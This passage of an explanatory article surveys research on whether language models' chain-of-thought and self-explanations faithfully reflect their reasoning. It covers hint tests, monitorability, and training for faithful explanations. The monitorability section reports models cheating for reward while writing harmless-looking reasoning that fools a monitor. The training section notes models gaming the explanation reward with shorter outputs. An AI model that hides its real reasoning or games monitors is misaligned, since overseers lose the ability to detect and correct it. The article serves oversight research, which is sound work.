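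To test the method, the researchers told a model to favour or penalise certain factors, either secretly or openly. The method detected 85 percent of the secret biases and correctly discarded all of the open ones. Some individual findings are less certain. For a third of the hidden factors, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect includes zero, and a changed name may suggest more about a person than gender or ethnicity. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore treat each result as a reason for an audit, not as proof of discrimination.

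The program needs only the model's outputs, so an employer could run it before using a model to screen CVs. It does not show why the model made any particular decision, as an explanation would.

### Is chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues first argued in 2025 that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model unless someone verifies it by other means. To measure how often researchers ignore this problem, they collected 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and had GPT-4o classify what each claimed. In 21.7 percent of the papers, the method or safety argument relied on the reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. The share was 14 of 35 for medical papers, 14 of 37 for autonomous robots, and 3 of 13 for law and finance. These samples are small, but the researchers checked them by hand. The other classifications depend more heavily on GPT-4o, which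 saw only extracts from each paper.

Zaman and Srivastava argue in their reply that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. An explanation that omits the professor's opinion but correctly describes the rest of the reasoning would be incomplete, not false.

They support this with two other tests of the chains of thought that didn't mention the hint. In many settings, replacing the whole chain with three dots changed the answer in more than 20 percent of cases. For one model, at least half of the chains the researchers could check passed an unlearning test. But a chain passes that test if any one of its steps affects the answer, even if the others don't.

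They also had the models answer each question many times. If a model leaves the professor out only sometimes, to save space, it should mention him eventually. Gemma 3 4B mentioned him at least once in 16 attempts about 90 percent of the time, while the other two models stayed below 50 percent. Extra attempts hardly helped when the hint was a hidden tag or a mark beside an option.

The 90 percent figure is less reassuring than it seems, because someone who asks for an explanation usually gets only one. A model that mentions the hint in only 13 percent of its explanations has an 89 percent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent attempts.

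According to the reply, hints can affect the answer *through* the chain of thought without appearing in it. In the loan decision, for example, the applicant's religion may have changed how the model described the debt, which may then have led to the rejection or approval. If so, the written reasoning did help to produce the decision, as Zaman and Srivastava would expect, but the applicant would still not learn that her religion had influenced it. It makes little difference to someone who wants to contest a decision whether researchers call that explanation unfaithful or incomplete.

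### Can reasoning be useful without being complete?

A developer who reads an AI agent's reasoning to see whether it is cheating needs only enough evidence to raise an alarm, not a complete explanation. Researchers use the term "monitorability" for how well someone can detect a model's misbehaviour from what it writes and does.

An agent that works for hours may write many passages of reasoning. If each of 50 passages independently has a 10 percent chance of revealing a plan to cheat, a monitor who reads them all has a 99.5 percent chance of seeing it at least once. A 10 percent chance of learning the real reason for a rejection would be almost useless to a job applicant who gets only one explanation. The monitor's 99.5 percent depends on the chances being independent, and a model that had learned to hide such plans might leave them out of every passage.

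The case for monitoring a model's reasoning text is strongest on tasks the model can't do without writing out intermediate steps. A model can answer √144 without any reasoning text, so any text it does write may have no effect on the answer. But a model planning an attack on a computer network may need to write the plan down to follow it. Scott Emmons and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models struggle to evade monitors when the task requires a chain of thought. Barez and colleagues accept that reasoning is useful for monitoring and suggest judging its faithfulness task by task.

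Even on a hard task, a model's written reasoning may not show everything the model does. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which adding meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, helped models solve problems they had previously failed, particularly if they had been trained to use the filler. The extra tokens gave the models more room to compute, but a reader would have learned nothing from them. Similarly, the reasoning in the hiring and loan experiments could have been necessary to the decision and still have left out the applicant's gender or religion.

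Training can also make reasoning harder to monitor. In a 2025 study, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor reading a model's chain of thought could detect when the model was cheating to get a reward. When they included the monitor's verdict in the reward, the model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to cheat. A company that trains its models to produce reasoning its monitors approve of may therefore become less able to detect cheating from that reasoning.

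OpenAI said in September 2026 that monitorability had fallen in its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Developers therefore can't assume that a monitor will work as well on a new model as it did on the previous one.

### Training models to give better explanations

If ordinary training never compares a model's explanation with the true cause of its output, developers could add that comparison. They don't know that cause, so they have to use a test of faithfulness instead. Researchers have done this in several ways.

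The simplest approach is to show the model examples to imitate. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) identifies a word that influenced the model's answer, puts it into a template explanation, and trains the model on the result. For the restaurant classifier that relies on "food", an example might be "The most important word was 'food'". The paper calls these explanations "pseudo-faithful" because nobody knows the model's full reasons. The explanations can only be as accurate as the method that picked the word.

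*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) has a language model explain its own answers and trains it to prefer the better explanations. The paper computes two attribution scores for each word of a question, one for the model's answer and one for its explanation. If the answer depends mostly on "sails" and "windy", a good explanation should depend on the same words. The paper uses a rank correlation to measure how closely the two sets of scores agree.

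For each question, the model wrote five explanations, and the researchers kept the one with the highest agreement, e⁺, and the one with the lowest, e⁻. Training then reduced

−log σ(β[log(π(e⁺)/π₀(e⁺)) − log(π(e⁻)/π₀(e⁻))]),

where π(e) is the probability that the model writes explanation e, π₀(e) is the same probability before training, σ is the logistic function and β is a setting. The quantity falls as e⁺ becomes more likely relative to e⁻. This method, direct preference optimisation, needs no example of a perfect explanation.

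Agreement had plenty of room to improve. On one set of common-sense questions, Llama 3.1 8B's average agreement, measured with LIME, was 0.18, with 0.05 for the worst of the five explanations and 0.32 for the best. Admoni and colleagues report that training raised agreement without making answers less accurate, and that the gains carried over to questions from other datasets.

Training on LIME scores did not produce similar gains when the researchers measured agreement using integrated gradients, or vice versa. As in Sun's experiments with tests of written reasoning, the model may partly have learned to satisfy the measure used in training. Agreement is also an indirect sign of faithfulness, since an explanation can depend on the right words in the question and still make a false claim about them.

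*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) trains a model more directly on what its explanations mention. The researchers take a question, such as why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and insert a word to make it "secretly stayed late". If the answer changes from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", the word influenced it. The model then explains its answer and earns a reward of 1 if it mentions an influential word or leaves out one that had no influence, and 0 otherwise. It writes 16 explanations for each prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

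This reward avoids a weakness of the hint test, which would give a perfect score to a model that mentions everything. Suppose a word influenced 50 answers out of 100, and the model mentions it in 40 of those and in 10 of the others. The correlation between influence and mention is

(40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / (50 × 50) = 0.6.

A model that always or never mentioned the word would get half of the possible reward, and Cheah and colleagues would score its correlation as zero.

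They trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. With inserted words, the correlation rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 and 0.40 for Qwen3. For hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", they report 0.664 and 0.607. If a model mentions hints half of the time, a correlation of 0.664 means that it correctly mentions or omits them in 83 percent of cases. However, the paper gives the same two figures for a different kind of training, in which the models only answered yes or no when asked whether the hint had changed their answer, so one pair may be a mistake.

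The yes-or-no training taught the models to detect influential words, but when they had to explain their answers, they often still wrote that such a word had made no difference.

Cheah and colleagues looked for signs that the models were gaming the reward. The models did not copy more of the prompt to make sure of including the right word, but they did write shorter explanations, especially when they detected no influence. A shorter explanation is less likely to mention something irrelevant, but it also gives the reader less information. A program checked for mentions by searching for forms of the inserted word, so a faithful paraphrase might have received no reward.

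Before training, the researchers determined which words influenced the model, and they did not update these findings as the model changed. A word that swayed the original model might no longer sway the trained one, so the reward could favour an explanation that was no longer true. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from changes in the models' decisions rather than better disclosure, and they did not measure those changes.

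*Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes the broader objective of scoring an explanation by how well it lets an outside judge predict what the model will do. Its example is a model that claims to refuse a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". That policy would be foolish, but if the claim is accurate, a developer learns exactly when the model will refuse too much or too little. Training could also raise the score by changing the model's behaviour to match its explanation, which a developer might welcome as long as the new behaviour was no worse than the old.

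Whichever objective researchers choose, the trained model also has to disclose influences that were not part of its training, and so far there is little sign of this. In Cheah and colleagues' study, the gains carried over to new sets of questions, but hardly at all from one kind of influence to another. The best result came from Llama 3.1, which scored 0.178 on hints about what a teacher or someone else believed after it had learned to report inserted words. Qwen3 showed no transfer. A model trained this way for the booking site might learn to report that a customer's opinion had swayed it, but still never mention that it labels reviews positive because they contain the word "food".
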